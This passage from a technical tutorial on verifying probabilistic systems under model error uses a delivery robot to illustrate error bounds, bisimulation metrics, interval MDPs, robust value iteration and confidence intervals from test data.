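Over unlimited time, failure is 100% certain if the brake has any chance of slipping, however small. Making the brake a thousand times better only delays the failure. The probability of eventual failure drops to 0% only when the chance of slipping is exactly zero. Mathematicians call this probability *discontinuous* at zero, because an arbitrarily small change in the model produces a large change in the answer. *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) gives a two-state example of the same kind.

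The step-by-step bound still holds, since 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ with d = 0.000001 gives exactly the failure probabilities in the table. A guarantee for one night of parking therefore weakens only a little, while a guarantee for all time is lost entirely. If engineers can't exclude a missing transition, they should state how long the guarantee is meant to last.

### Relative errors

To get a guarantee that has no time limit and changes gradually with the modelling error, one has to assume that the same transitions have nonzero probability in the model and the system. Solan proved that under this condition, the long-run average payoff of a stochastic game, which is an MDP with two opposing players, varies continuously with the transition probabilities. The result also covers Markov chains and ordinary MDPs, which are special cases of these games.

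Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, calls two such models *structurally equivalent* and puts numbers on the change. Let ε be the largest relative error, so that each real probability is at most 1 + ε times the modelled one and at least the modelled one divided by 1 + ε. In a Markov chain with n states, the probability of eventually failing then changes by a factor of at most

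(1 + ε)²ⁿ,

and by at most (1 + ε)²ⁿ − 1 in absolute terms. If engineers know only the largest absolute error in any single probability, they can divide it by the smallest positive probability in the model to get a value for ε. A missing transition makes the relative error infinite, and the bound then gives no information.

The exponent comes from a result on Markov chains by Freidlin and Wentzell. It expresses the probability of leaving a region at a particular state as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. Neither polynomial has negative coefficients, and no term multiplies more than n probabilities. If each probability is off by a factor of at most 1 + ε, the numerator can therefore change by a factor of at most (1 + ε)ⁿ, and the denominator by up to the same factor in the opposite direction.

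For the robot, the fraction is c/(c + a), the chance that a trip ends in a collision, given that it ends. Each term contains only one probability, so an exponent of 2 is enough, rather than the 6 in the general formula for three states. If every probability is within 10%, the real collision rate is at most 1% × 1.1² = 1.21%, or 1.77% by the general formula. Both satisfy the requirement. But if an error of 0.001 makes the true collision probability per step double the modelled one, ε = 1 and the limits become 4% and 64%, whereas the weighted bound gives 2%. Relative bounds are a poor choice when a small probability may be off by a large factor.

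They also get worse as models grow. Chatterjee shows that some worsening is unavoidable, using a random walk along a line of states that stops when it reaches either end. From the middle of a line of 101 states, a fair walk reaches the left end with probability 50%. If each step goes left with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5, that rises to about 55%. The formula has the right pattern of growth, but here it allows for a change of about 50 percentage points, ten times the actual change.

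Discount factors very close to 1 are another reason to use relative errors. In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) study games in which two players move at the same time. Their bound for absolute errors grows as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and some of their discount factors are so close to 1 that the bound is useful only for tiny errors. They use it only to discard extremely small probabilities from the players' strategies. They round the remaining probabilities to a fixed relative precision, and their error bound for this rounding doesn't depend on the discount factor.

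These papers mostly concern the best achievable result. Chatterjee also shows that, in games where players take turns, an optimal strategy for the model remains nearly optimal in any structurally equivalent game close enough to it. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies robustness to players' uncertain time preferences and poses robustness to imprecise transition probabilities as an open problem.

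Chatterjee defends the assumption that the model and the deployed system have the same possible transitions, arguing that engineers typically know which variables can change in a given state and lack only the exact probabilities. That is more plausible for software than for a sidewalk, where something that never happened during testing may still be possible. The frozen planning program on the robot's list is a transition missing from the model.

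A missing transition does little harm in a state that the model soon leaves. For an unmodelled exit from *driving*, the weighted bound adds only ten times the exit's per-step probability. Missing transitions are most worth searching for in states that the model never leaves, such as parked, docked or switched off.

### Models with different states

The bounds above compare probabilities over the same states. But engineers often compare a small model with a detailed simulator that tracks positions, speeds and pedestrians. To do this, they first give every state in both a label, such as "driving", "arrived" or "collided". Two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. An observer who sees only the labels then can't tell which of the two states a run started from.

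Exact bisimilarity is too strict for estimated probabilities, so Bian and Abate use an approximate version. Two states match up to ε if they have the same label and, for any set of states that one may move into, the other moves into matching states with a probability at most ε lower. The bound for k steps is still 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Suppose a simulator divides driving into open sidewalk, where the robot collides with probability 0.0005 per step, and road crossings, where it collides with probability 0.0015. If the robot arrives with probability 0.099 per step in both, each matches the model's single driving state up to 0.0005. Over ten steps, the simulator's collision rate then differs from the model's by at most 0.5 percentage points, however the robot moves between sidewalk and crossings. Bian and Abate also show that a looser definition in the literature allows the error to reach 100% in two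 steps, however small ε is.

A *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no match with a distance between 0 and 1. For Markov chains, this distance is the lowest probability, over all ways of linking the two models' random choices, that they ever show different labels when run side by side. The models' probabilities of eventually reaching any given label differ by at most this distance, however many steps that takes.

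Without that restriction, the discontinuity returns. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two states are each at distance 0.05 from a third. When the transition probabilities change slightly, one distance grows in proportion to the change, while the other jumps to 1. Anyone who used the second distance to justify replacing one model with the other could be badly wrong because of a tiny measurement error.

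The same researchers had already proposed a stricter form of equivalence in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025). It requires that the linked runs can be made to meet in the same state with probability 1. In 2026, Fatmi and colleagues proved that, for bisimilar states, this is exactly the condition under which small errors cause only small distances. They extended the result to states that aren't bisimilar and found a polynomial-time test, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The test adds little to the time needed to compute the distance, so it is worth running whenever the probabilities come from data. Choosing a different metric may not avoid the problem, since Jaeger, Mao and colleagues found in *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes* that two desirable continuity properties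 of such distances conflict.

For MDPs, the metric also has to account for actions and rewards. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, uses the distance D that satisfies

D(s, t) = maxₐ [(1 − γ)|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γK(s, t, a)].

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. K(s, t, a) is the smallest total of probability moved times distance D needed to turn the distribution of next states from s into the one from t under action a. D appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method is to start from a guess for D and apply the equation repeatedly.

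Pérez proved that D is also the robust value of a *robust MDP*, which is an MDP whose transition probabilities may take any values in a given set. The robust value is the best that a policy can guarantee against the worst of those probabilities. The robust MDP used to compute D has pairs (s, t) as its states and the scaled reward differences as its rewards, and its permitted probabilities are all the ways of linking the next steps from s and t. The policy picks actions that make the two states look as different as possible, and the worst-case probabilities link the next steps so that the two states look as similar as possible.

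This connection lets researchers apply algorithms for robust MDPs to bisimulation metrics. One of these, robust policy iteration, was faster than the usual method in Pérez's experiments. It runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed and the uncertain probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. If the discount factor is part of the input, deciding whether some policy achieves a given robust value is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed policy quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. Such a method would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which researchers have long tried to do. When different actions in a state share uncertain probabilities, the best upper bound Pérez gives is PSPACE, a class that may include much harder problems. These limits don't affect engineers who have already fixed the policy, because both models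 are then Markov chains, which earlier methods can compare in polynomial time.

### Which bound to use

| Situation | Suitable bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A short mission of known length | 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ | Approaches 100% as the mission gets longer |
| A discounted total of rewards | Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma | Gives little weight to distant accidents |
| A task that ends by itself, such as a delivery | Error at each state times expected visits | Infinite if the model can stay for ever in a state with an error |
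| A very small failure probability, with every possible transition known | Chatterjee's relative bound | Grows quickly with the number of states |
| Models with different states | Approximate bisimulation or a bisimulation metric | The distance may jump after a tiny change |

Very small probabilities need a separate bound because an absolute error can be far larger than the probability itself. Suppose the model of a better robot has a collision probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per step and an average delivery of ten steps, so the proven collision rate is one in a billion deliveries. If d is still 0.001, the weighted bound adds one percentage point, which is ten million times the proven rate. A proven rate of one in a million would give practically the same final guarantee. To guarantee a real rate of at most two in a billion, engineers would need d to be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

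A relative error of 10% leaves the guarantee at 1.21 in a billion. However, estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to within 10% is extremely difficult, because the event almost never happens in tests. A single way to crash that the model omits, with probability 10⁻⁹ per step, would also raise the crash rate by ten in a billion.

For a model with 1,000 states, the general formula gives a factor of more than 10⁸² for a 10% error. Keeping the factor below 2 requires every probability to be accurate to about 0.035%, which few measured models achieve. Engineers with a large model can often get a tighter bound by directly computing the worst case over all the permitted probabilities, because that calculation uses the model's structure instead of just its number of states.

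## Verifying against every model in a set of intervals

Such a calculation starts from intervals. Engineers may be able to justify the claim that the delivery robot's probability of collision per step lies between 0.0005 and 0.002, even if they can't show that it is exactly 0.001. They can express this range in an *interval Markov chain*, which has the same states as an ordinary Markov chain but gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. An *interval MDP* has such limits for every action in every state. Each represents all the ordinary models whose probabilities stay within the limits and add up to 1 in each state.

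If every true probability lies in its interval, the real system is itself a member of the family. Therefore

lowest failure probability in the family ≤ real failure probability ≤ highest failure probability in the family.

In the three-premise argument, the relation R is now "every true probability lies in its interval". A real robot can satisfy this relation, and preservation follows almost immediately. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this transfer theorem for continuous systems, where each state of the model represents a region of real positions and speeds.

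With a limit of 3%, the robot meets the requirement if the highest failure probability in the family is at most 3%, and fails it if the lowest is above 3%. If 3% lies between the two, the calculation doesn't show whether the robot meets the requirement, and engineers need narrower intervals or a more reliable robot.

Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean introduced interval MDPs in 2000, calling them "bounded-parameter MDPs". They proved that, for a fixed policy, one model in the family is the worst from every starting state, so software doesn't have to search for a separate worst model for each state. Their algorithms discounted future rewards, but Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) showed in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* that the method also works without discounting for the probability of ever reaching a given set of states, and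 that the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the model. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed the theory of robust MDPs, in which the permitted probabilities can form sets of other shapes.

### The robot's worst case

Suppose the robot's collision probability per step lies in [0.0005, 0.002] and its arrival probability in [0.08, 0.12]. The remaining probability, that it is still driving, then lies between 0.878 and 0.9195.

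*Robust value iteration* finds the highest collision rate in the family. Let x be the current estimate of that rate for a robot that is now driving, starting from x = 0. The software then repeats four steps:

1. Rank the possible next states from worst to best by their current estimates. "Collided" counts as 1, "driving" as x and "arrived" as 0.
2. Give each next state its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and filling each one up to its upper limit before moving to the next.
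4. Replace x with the average of the estimates under these probabilities.

The greedy choice in step 3 is correct because moving probability from a better state to a worse one can only raise the average. For the best case, the software assigns probability to the best state first.

| Next state | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collided | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
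| Still driving | 0.878 | 0.9195 | 0.918 | 0.8795 |
| Arrived | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The lower limits add up to 0.9585, which leaves 0.0415 to hand out. In the worst case, "collided" takes 0.0015 of this and "driving" takes the other 0.04. Each round then replaces x with 0.002 + 0.918x. The estimates are 0.2%, 0.38% and 0.55% after the first three rounds, 1.40% after ten and 2.41% after 50. They approach the solution of x = 0.002 + 0.918x, which is

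0.002/0.082 = 2.44%.

The robot therefore passes for every model in the family. The best case is 0.0005/0.1205, or 0.41%.

Because these estimates rise from below, stopping early understates the risk. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several improved versions of value iteration that deal with this kind of inaccuracy. One remedy is to run a second calculation starting from x = 100%. Its estimates fall towards 2.44%, so each is a valid upper limit.

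The general bounds are much looser on the same intervals. Some permitted chains differ from the original model by 0.022 in total variation distance, so the weighted bound allows a collision rate of 1% + 10 × 0.022 = 23%. The relative bound allows 4%, since the collision probability may be twice the modelled one. Both bounds use only the size of the largest error, while the intervals also show which probabilities can be wrong and in which direction.

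If engineers know only the total (L1) error in each state, a similar greedy method works. Suilen and colleagues describe how to add half of the error to the probability of the worst next state and take the same amount from the best ones. With an L1 error of 0.002, the robot's probabilities become 0.002, 0.900 and 0.098, and the collision rate is 2%, the same limit that the weighted bound gave.

The analysis so far assumes a fixed policy, such as a trained network. If engineers are still designing the policy, robust value iteration can also choose the action with the best worst-case outcome in each state.

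### One unknown model or a changing one

There are two ways to interpret the family of models. Under *static* uncertainty, one fixed but unknown model in the family is the true one. Under *dynamic* uncertainty, the probabilities may change at every step, as long as they stay within their intervals. According to *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2006), Jonsson and Larsen assumed static uncertainty when they introduced interval Markov chains, while Kozine and Utkin, who introduced them independently, assumed dynamic uncertainty.

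The worst case under dynamic uncertainty is at least as bad as with fixed probabilities, since dynamic uncertainty also allows the probabilities to stay the same. For the robot, the two worst cases are equal. However long it has been driving, the worst probabilities are those that make a collision as likely as possible and an arrival as unlikely as possible, so changing them along the way can't raise the collision rate. Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar with the general result that the two worst cases are equal for a total reward if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently and the policy depends only on the current state. The same holds for the probability of reaching a state in an interval Markov chain.

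The 2.44% limit therefore also holds for a robot whose dynamics drift, for instance because its brakes fade or the sidewalk gets wet. The probabilities may even depend on what happened earlier in the trip, as long as they stay within their intervals.

But the limits have to hold on bad days too. Suppose ice raises the collision probability to 0.01 on one day in ten, and on other days it is 0.001. The average, 0.0019, lies in the interval, but on icy days the true value is five times the upper limit, and about 9% of deliveries end in a collision.

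Static and dynamic uncertainty can give different answers in at least three situations:

- **Deadlines.** If the specification covers only the next 100 steps, the worst probabilities may depend on how many steps are left. With one step left, a small immediate risk is worse than a dangerous route further on. With 50 steps left, it may be the other way round.
- **Two probability claims in one specification.** Suppose the robot turns left at a junction with probability p, between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise turns right. The specification is that at least one of the two turns has probability at most 0.5. This is true for every fixed p. Under dynamic uncertainty as Sen and colleagues define it, each half of the claim has to hold for its own worst p, so both halves fail.
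- **Policies that can't see the full state.** Suilen and colleagues report that the two values may then differ even if the probabilities vary independently. A policy with memory can gradually learn how a fixed environment behaves, but this is of less use if the environment keeps changing.

When a specification only limits the probability of failure, dynamic uncertainty is the safer assumption. It is also easier to check when a specification combines several probability claims. Sen and colleagues proved that checking such specifications is NP-hard and co-NP-hard under static uncertainty, but they found no comparable lower bound for dynamic uncertainty. Both problems are in PSPACE.

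### The price of treating states independently

Robust value iteration can handle one state at a time because it assumes that the probabilities in each state can take any permitted values, regardless of the values in other states. Researchers call this assumption *rectangularity*, because two probabilities that vary independently, each in its own interval, fill a rectangle when plotted against each other.

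The assumption can make a guarantee much too pessimistic. Suppose the robot makes a delivery in a courtyard with an automatic gate. It gets trapped if the gate is open when it arrives and shut when it tries to leave. Each time, the gate is open with the same unknown probability p, between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot gets trapped with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p = 0.5.

An interval model has one interval for the probability that the gate is open on the way in and another for the way out, and the two probabilities can vary independently. In the worst case, the gate is open with probability 0.9 on the way in and shut with probability 0.9 on the way out, so the robot gets trapped with probability 0.81. If the requirement is that the robot gets trapped on at most 30% of trips, the robot meets it, but the interval model can't be used to prove this.

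The higher figure is sometimes accurate. If the gate is usually open in the morning and usually shut in the evening, a robot that enters in the morning and leaves in the evening may get trapped 81% of the time. Engineers should link two probabilities only if they have good reason to think the probabilities vary together.

Keeping such links usually makes the calculation harder. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and others on finding the worst-case discounted reward of a fixed policy under static uncertainty. A set is *convex* if any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted.

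| Permitted probabilities | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Convex and independent for each state and action, as in interval MDPs | Polynomial time |
| Convex, with links between actions in the same state | Polynomial time |
| Links between different states | NP-hard |
| Not convex | NP-hard |

Researchers have looked for sets that link different states but still allow a fast calculation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that in general only rectangular sets allow a state-by-state calculation. Some linked sets also allow it if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The best-known example is *r-rectangularity*, where all the probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors. But in those cases the worst case, including for a fixed policy, is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains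 the linked one, so the links don't make the bound any tighter.

A short list of complete models is often a good compromise. If engineers can describe the possible surroundings with a few models, such as a dry, a wet and an icy city, they can compute a fixed policy's failure probability in each and take the highest. But designing one policy for the whole list can be very hard. According to Suilen and colleagues, deciding whether some policy reaches its goal with probability 1 in every model on a list of arbitrary length is PSPACE-complete.

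A *parametric model*, in which several transitions share an unknown such as p, preserves the links between those transitions exactly. Suilen and colleagues report that the usual question, whether some parameter values make every policy meet the specification, is NP-complete for a fixed number of parameters when policies are simple. When the number of parameters isn't fixed, the question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. These are worst-case results, and the gate example, which has only one parameter, can be solved in one line of algebra.

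### From continuous motion to intervals

A real robot has a position and a speed, not three states. To verify a continuous system, engineers can replace it with an interval MDP, called an *abstraction*. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Divide the region of interest into cells, and make each cell a state.
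2. For each action and each pair of cells, find the lowest and highest probability of moving to the second cell from any point in the first. These are the limits of the interval.
3. Add a state for leaving the region, and count it as a failure.
4. Count a cell as forbidden if any part of it touches a forbidden area, and as a goal only if all of it lies in the goal area.

Suppose the robot is up to one metre from the kerb. At each step it moves sideways by a random distance, with every value from 0.5 metres left to 0.5 metres right equally likely. If it is x metres from the kerb, it drops into the road with probability 0.5 − x, or 0 if x is more than 0.5.

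| Cell (distance from the kerb) | Probability of dropping into the road |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 m | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.25 m | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 m | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 0 |

In this example the dynamics are known exactly, so the intervals have width only because each cell groups different states together. This width is the *discretisation error*. The worst-case calculation in effect places the robot at the most dangerous point of its cell at every step, even if no real robot could move from one such point to the next. When the probabilities are also uncertain, each interval has to cover both that uncertainty and the discretisation error.

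Smaller cells usually help, but their number grows quickly. Halving the width of the cells in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64 and the number of pairs of cells by 4,096. The improvement isn't always steady, either. In Mathiesen and colleagues' experiments, the error sometimes rose slightly when the cells no longer lined up with the edges of the goal. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example from a related method in which narrower intervals don't reduce the error. Its authors conjecture, but don't prove, that the error eventually shrinks to zero.

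An older approach uses an ordinary MDP, computing the probabilities from one representative point in each cell and adding an error bound at the end. According to *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026), that bound depends on the number of steps, the size of the cells and how quickly the probabilities change with position. Interval MDPs include the error in the model itself, which usually gives tighter results. Mathiesen and colleagues compared SySCoRe, a tool that uses ordinary MDPs, with their own interval method on a car-parking problem over 100 steps. With 2,500 cells, the average error was 0.265 for SySCoRe and 0.020 for the interval method.

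The interval method needed far fewer cells than SySCoRe but more memory. It reached an error of 0.007 with 22,500 cells and 938 megabytes, while SySCoRe reached 0.006 with 360,000 cells and 115 megabytes. Mathiesen and colleagues expect their method to do better in higher dimensions, where the number of cells matters most. They couldn't test this against SySCoRe, which can divide only two-dimensional systems into cells.

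### Tighter and smaller abstractions

An ordinary interval MDP stores a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability for every pair of cells. Mathiesen and colleagues store limits for each dimension separately, which is possible if the random disturbances in different dimensions are independent. Their six-dimensional test problem has eight cells along each axis, so a standard abstraction needs limits for 262,144 possible destinations from each starting cell. Theirs needs limits for only 54, because each of the six axes has eight destinations plus one for leaving the region. Their abstraction used 237 megabytes, while the standard one would have needed about 1.1 terabytes. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps, averaged over the starting cells, was 0.958.

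This format also gives tighter bounds, because multiplying the limits for the separate axes to get limits for each cell allows combinations that no independent disturbances could produce. On a four-dimensional model of a building's automation system, the average guaranteed probability of staying safe was 0.263 with this format, compared with 0.090 with an earlier interval method and 0.174 with IMPaCT, a tool that computes the limits more precisely.

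Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, address another source of pessimism. In their example, the disturbance falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 1/5. For one of these ranges, the system always lands in either cell s₅ or cell s₆, but which one is uncertain. The lower limit on the probability of entering each cell is therefore 0. An interval MDP then permits a model that never enters either cell, although the real system enters one of them at least a fifth of the time. Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign the probability of 1/5 to the pair of cells and assume the worse of the two. They prove that this *set-valued MDP* gives tighter guarantees than an interval MDP with the same cells. The calculation needs no linear programming.

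*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, November 2026) extended the axis-by-axis idea to systems with unknown dynamics by deriving the limits from observed transitions. The method's guaranteed probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher than those from a standard interval abstraction, and its abstraction took up to 23 times less memory. The method still requires independent disturbances and a known limit on how fast the next position can change with the present one.

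Riccardi and colleagues made abstractions that tolerate differences in the policy. Each abstract action stands for a range of steering and speed commands, and the guarantee holds for any controller that stays within the range. They wanted to leave the controller free to save energy, but the guarantee would also cover a motor that carries out commands slightly wrongly, or a rounding error in the controller. They tested the method mainly on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without entering forbidden areas.

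| Permitted deviation in steering command | Permitted deviation in speed command | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.992 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.121 |

Allowing for small deviations from the model barely weakens the guarantee, but allowing for larger ones weakens it sharply. Engineers who rely on such a margin should therefore compute the guarantee for several sizes of deviation, because a guarantee that is strong at one size may be much weaker at a slightly larger one.

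Several free tools can do these calculations. PRISM and Storm, both general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, accept interval MDPs. Suilen and colleagues consider PRISM slightly more advanced for intervals and Storm better for shared parameters. IntervalMDP.jl, written in Julia, supports both interval MDPs and the axis-by-axis format. IMPaCT builds the abstraction from a continuous system and then checks it.

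### Signs that the result means little

When the intervals are too wide, the lower bound approaches 0 and the upper bound approaches 1. On the building benchmark, the new method almost tripled the average guaranteed probability of staying safe, to 0.263, but the average upper bound was still 0.997. For a neural-network model of a cart balancing a pole, the guaranteed probability averaged 0.004, even with 192,000 cells. A low guaranteed probability is not evidence that the system is dangerous, because the cells may just be too large. Engineers can check this by shrinking the cells and changing nothing else. If the bounds hardly move, the cause is the uncertain probabilities or the system itself.

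Intervals that include zero bring back the problem of missing transitions. Suppose the robot's arrival probability ranges from 0 to 0.12. In the worst case, it never arrives and keeps driving until it collides, so the collision probability rises from 2.44% to 100%. The probability of a collision within the first 100 steps would be 18%. Lowering the minimum collision probability to 0 leaves the worst case at 2.44%. A lower limit of zero is therefore dangerous mainly for transitions that lead to safety.

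Many algorithms assume that every model in the family has the same possible transitions. Suilen and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of an interval MDP, although they note that some statistical methods don't need it. In abstractions, a transition's lower bound of zero may come from the method rather than the system. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attributes such zeros to reachable sets that the software has deliberately enlarged to include unobserved transitions.

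States missing from the model, such as one for a frozen planning program, leave no trace in the bounds. A partial remedy is to add a state called "anything else" and count it as a failure, much as abstractions do for leaving the region. If the robot enters this state with probability at most u per step, its worst case becomes

(0.002 + u)/(0.082 + u),

which stays below 3% only if u is less than about 0.00047. Engineers would then have to show that everything they left out of the model, taken together, happens less than about once in 2,100 steps.

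## Getting intervals from data and stating the confidence

Engineers get such limits by counting. Suppose testers watch the delivery robot for n steps of driving and see k collisions. The observed frequency, k/n, estimates the collision probability, but the true value may be higher. A *confidence interval* allows for this. A method for computing intervals has 99% confidence if, whatever the true probability, at most 1% of repeated experiments would produce an interval that misses it.

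### From counts to limits

The simplest test allows no collisions. If a robot has a 0.002 probability of colliding at each step, its probability of completing n steps without a collision is 0.998ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 2,301. A collision-free run of 2,301 steps, or about 230 deliveries, therefore shows with 99% confidence that the collision probability per step is at most 0.002.

A good robot, with a true collision probability of 0.001 per step, will probably fail this test, because it averages 2.3 collisions in 2,301 steps and has only a 10% chance of having none. A longer test can allow some collisions. With 19,700 steps and a limit of 25 collisions, a robot at 0.002 still passes at most 1% of the time, while a robot at 0.001 passes about 90% of the time. But even the better robot has about 20 collisions during the test, which is too many for a public sidewalk, so the testers would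 need a simulator or a closed course, which may not resemble the sidewalk.

The choice of formula also matters. Let δ be the permitted chance of error, here 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

A half-width of 0.001 then takes about 2.65 million steps. The number is so large because the formula has to work for every probability, including ½, where observed frequencies vary most. The Clopper–Pearson interval instead uses the exact distribution of the count. It leaves out a candidate probability if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have had a chance below δ/2. For 20 collisions in 20,000 steps, the two methods give these intervals:

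| Method | 99% interval for the collision probability |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.0125 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0005 to 0.0017 |

### Sharing out the confidence

The robot's worst case depends on an upper limit for collisions and a lower limit for arrivals. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of error, so for 99% confidence overall, each can have a 0.5% chance of error. If the 20,000 steps include 20 collisions and 1,980 arrivals, the Clopper–Pearson limits are 0.00173 and 0.0937. The worst-case collision rate is then 0.00173/(0.00173 + 0.0937), or 1.8%, and the robot passes. With Hoeffding's limits, the rate is 12.5% for the same data.

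Sharing the confidence among many transitions increases the number of steps slowly, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. With a million unknown transitions, each gets an error of 10⁻⁸, and a test without collisions takes 9,202 steps instead of 2,301. The greater difficulty is that every transition needs its own observations, including those in states that the robot rarely visits.

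For a robot this simple, the testers could skip the intervals and count how many deliveries end in a collision. Twenty collisions in 2,000 deliveries give a 99% upper limit of about 1.65% on the collision probability, without assuming that the chain has no memory. Intervals are more useful when a failure requires several rare events. Suppose a crash happens only if the lidar, the brakes and a backup system all fail, each with probability at most 0.001. About 5,700 trials of each part without a failure are enough to support a crash probability of at most 10⁻⁹, while testing the whole machine would take 4.6 billion trials. But the smaller number is enough only if the three probabilities can be multiplied, and they can't be if one cause, such as a power cut, can disable all three parts.

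### Stopping when the result looks good

These intervals are valid only if the testers choose the number of steps in advance. If they instead restart the count after every collision and stop at the first clean run of 2,301 steps, every robot eventually passes. A robot with a collision probability just above 0.002 passes after about 49,500 steps on average, and the 99% confidence stated on its certificate is false.

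*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar error in the research literature. Many methods collect data, build an interval MDP, solve it, and repeat until the bounds are close enough, but they use the full error allowance in every round. According to the paper, this invalidates the correctness proofs in six earlier papers. Kueffner and colleagues found no case where the existing programs reliably failed, because Hoeffding's inequality gives such loose bounds, but the procedure is known to be unsound for some settings with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

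One remedy works like a bet against the claim that the robot's collision probability is 0.002 or more per step. The testers start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.998 after each step without a collision, and halve it after each collision. These factors compare how likely the outcome is at a collision probability of 0.001 and at 0.002. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The testers can therefore check the stake after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 100. If the true probability is 0.001, this takes about 15,000 steps on average.

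Intervals that hold at every sample size at once are called *confidence sequences*. Kueffner and colleagues build their best ones from similar bets, but update the alternative from the data instead of fixing it at 0.001. Their most efficient method directly bounds the averages that value iteration uses, without estimating individual probabilities. On standard test models, their software needed about 50 times fewer samples than the earlier sound method. Much of that gain was possible without the new method, since their best version of the older procedure needed only four to five times as many samples as the most efficient new one.

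### Transitions that share a cause

Data on one transition also help estimate others that depend on the same unknowns. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. An interval for one position limits θ₁ and θ₂, which in turn limits the probabilities at every other position.

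In one version of the rover problem, 100,000 simulated runs with separate intervals put the best policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797, with 99.9% confidence. With the shared parameters, the same runs narrowed this range to between 0.488 and 0.515. When the software could choose which actions to sample next, the approach improved data efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

The method can also reveal that a model is wrong. Suppose engineers assume that the robot is equally likely to hit something at every glass shopfront. If one street gives an interval of 0.0005 to 0.002 and another gives 0.004 to 0.006, no single value fits both. The engineers would miss this conflict if they used each street's interval separately. If their assumption is correct, such a conflict has a probability of at most δ, so finding one is evidence against the assumption.

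### What the statistics assume

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | Ice affects every step on the same day | Collisions cluster on a few days |
| The possible next states are known | The planning program freezes | Nothing, until it happens |
| The states are really Markov | The brakes fade during a trip | Collisions become more frequent late in a trip |
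| Testing and deployment have the same conditions | Engineers retrain the policy after the test | Frequencies in operation leave their intervals |

Suppose one day in ten is icy. Testers who collect all 20,000 steps in five days have a 59% chance of seeing no ice. If they see none, collecting more steps on those same days narrows the interval but makes it no more relevant to icy days. They need 44 separate days for a 99% chance of including at least one icy day.

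Kueffner and colleagues explain that a guarantee from data depends heavily on knowing the possible next states. If engineers don't know them but know a minimum probability for every possible transition, they can rule out transitions they haven't seen by collecting enough data. With a minimum of 0.0001, ruling out a particular transition at 99% confidence takes 46,050 steps. If they know neither, no finite amount of data can support a guarantee for unlimited time, because an unseen transition may be arbitrarily rare. An "anything else" state requires less knowledge. To show that the robot enters it less than about once in 2,100 steps, testers need about 9,800 steps in which nothing outside the model happens.

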